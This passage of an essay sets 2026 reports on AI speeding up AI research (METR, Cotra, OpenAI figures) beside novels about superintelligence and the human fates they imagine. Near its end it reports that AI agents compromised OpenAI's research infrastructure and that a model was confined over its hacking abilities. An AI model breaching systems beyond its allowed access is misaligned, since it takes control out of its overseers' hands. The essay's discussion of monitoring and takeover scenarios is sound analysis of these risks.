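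Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and sees no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. Outsiders can't properly check this figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The result still surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

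Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of AI progress. If half of past progress came from better algorithms and half from more training compute, and compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, that takes 3², or nine, times the labour. Because ideas also get used up faster, Cotra settles on roughly ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff report informally. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

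The tenfold figure is hard to reconcile with results at OpenAI. By Thorstad's arithmetic, researchers can be ten times as productive only if AI removes nine-tenths of their work or they can replace the slow parts with something else. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the priorities and had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The two companies may differ, but one would expect performance this uneven if bottlenecks remained.

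Ramez Naam, who argued in 2014 that the singularity was further away than it appeared, makes a related complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares the forecast and actual lengths of tasks that AI can finish with 80 percent reliability. Benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, so its result may overstate progress on messier ones.

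The doubling at Anthropic suggests that p has recently been above 1, provided that equal steps on METR's index represent equal percentage gains in capability. But it covers only one company over one year. Thorstad criticised Chalmers for inferring a general rule from a single comparison between what Alan Turing and an average person could design. A year of acceleration is better evidence than that, but it doesn't show that growth would stay fast through a thousandfold gain.

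*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some observers take AI's growing role in research as evidence that full automation is on the way, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software. The computer scientist Mark Riedl called the companies' announcements a "hype train", Scientific American reported. METR's findings that AI is already speeding up its own development rebut part of that criticism, but they don't settle how far the process will go.

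### Whether people could understand the result

Vinge and Egan disagree less than they seem to, because they mean different things by understanding. Vinge doubts that anyone could predict a greater mind's ideas, while Egan believes that people could follow them, given enough time. Very few people could have invented calculus, but millions of students learn it because others have broken it into small steps. How much people understood of a greater mind's ideas would therefore depend partly on whether it explained them.

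The Vile Offspring in *Accelerando* don't explain themselves. A person could join Economics 2.0 and perhaps come to understand it, but little of the person would be left by then. The citizens in *Diaspora* explain themselves, but many fleshers reject a warning that they have no time to check. Even if Egan is right about comprehension, people might not be able to act on what a greater mind told them.

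Watts's scramblers defeat a different method of prediction, one people often use on each other, which is to imagine themselves in the other's place. This fails if the other mind feels nothing or has feelings very unlike ours. Someone who studied only behaviour and goals could do without empathy, as Deep Blue's programmers did when they predicted that it would win. But the crew of *Theseus* never learn what Rorschach wants, and this limits them more than their uncertainty about its inner life.

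Current AI doesn't fit any of the novels very well. It readily explains itself in ordinary language, but people can't yet reliably check those explanations against what happens inside it. OpenAI warns that more capable systems may become harder to monitor.

### What happens to people

The endings differ mainly because the authors made different assumptions about what the machines want and which resources they need.

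- **Killed:** The Blight has a goal that people might interrupt. It spares the staff of the High Lab only while they are useful.
- **Absorbed:** The Blight also wants people's bodies, ships and positions, and controlling a person is easier than building a replacement. In *Accelerando*, people join Economics 2.0 voluntarily because those who join get richer.
- **Outcompeted:** People and posthumans need the same matter and sunlight. The posthumans make more profitable use of them, and nobody enforces people's property rights.
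- **Used:** The TechnoCore needs something that only human brains can supply.
- **Copied:** The Sobornost has no safer or cheaper source of skilled minds than people. Its Founders also believe that a person is a pattern, so they can regard copying as rescue.
- **Left alone:** The Powers can't think where people live, and the polises already have all the resources they want.

Changing one assumption in these stories often changes the ending. If the Core could do everything with ordinary processors, it would have no reason to keep people for their brains, and the Volatiles would face one fewer objection. The Sobornost depends on uploading arriving before other capable AI. In reality AI came first, so a ruler today who wanted a billion obedient workers would have little reason to scan anybody.

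Being outcompeted requires the fewest special assumptions, since it doesn't depend on malice, invented physics or any unusual property of the human brain. *Gradual Disempowerment* reaches a similar result with ordinary companies and governments. This scenario does require that people lose the power to enforce their claims, so a state that kept control of its courts and police could prevent it.

Banks's Culture depends instead on the Minds caring about people. Unlike the other arrangements, this would protect people even if both sides wanted the same resources, but Banks doesn't explain how anyone could ensure that the Minds care.

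### The AI that arrived

Stross's agents are the closest thing in these novels to the AI of 2026. Manfred Macx sends software to research whatever interests him and gets the results later. OpenAI's researchers now do much the same, often with several agents at once. By mid-August, the agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked.

The minds in these novels come from brain scans, evolution or an alien archive. None of the novelists expected a company to make a general-purpose mind by training it on human writing. Stross's lobsters learn English from children's television and Rorschach learns it from human conversation, but both could think before they learned to talk. A language model acquires language and most of its knowledge together from people, so it starts with far more knowledge of human life than the scramblers have, although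 this doesn't guarantee it will care about people.

Nor does anyone in these stories sell the public access to a mind like this. The archaeologists at the High Lab plan to keep their discovery secret until they can profit from it, and the billionaire in "Crystal Nights" hides his processor. Today anyone can pay to use a capable model. By OpenAI's measure, its median researcher uses more than $600 worth of its models a day, at the prices it charges outside programmers. But companies hold some models back, and METR's study of Anthropic included data on unreleased ones.

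The novelists also did not foresee developers who look for faults in their own systems and publish what they find. Anthropic issued a report on the risks of its models in August 2026 and let METR examine it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

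In July OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a training service, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security, and described the episode publicly in September. Vinge's researchers noticed too late to do the same. Restricting one model may do little to slow a company down, however. In the same account, OpenAI said that in August it confined its Astra model to more secure systems after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but researchers gave more to other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop.
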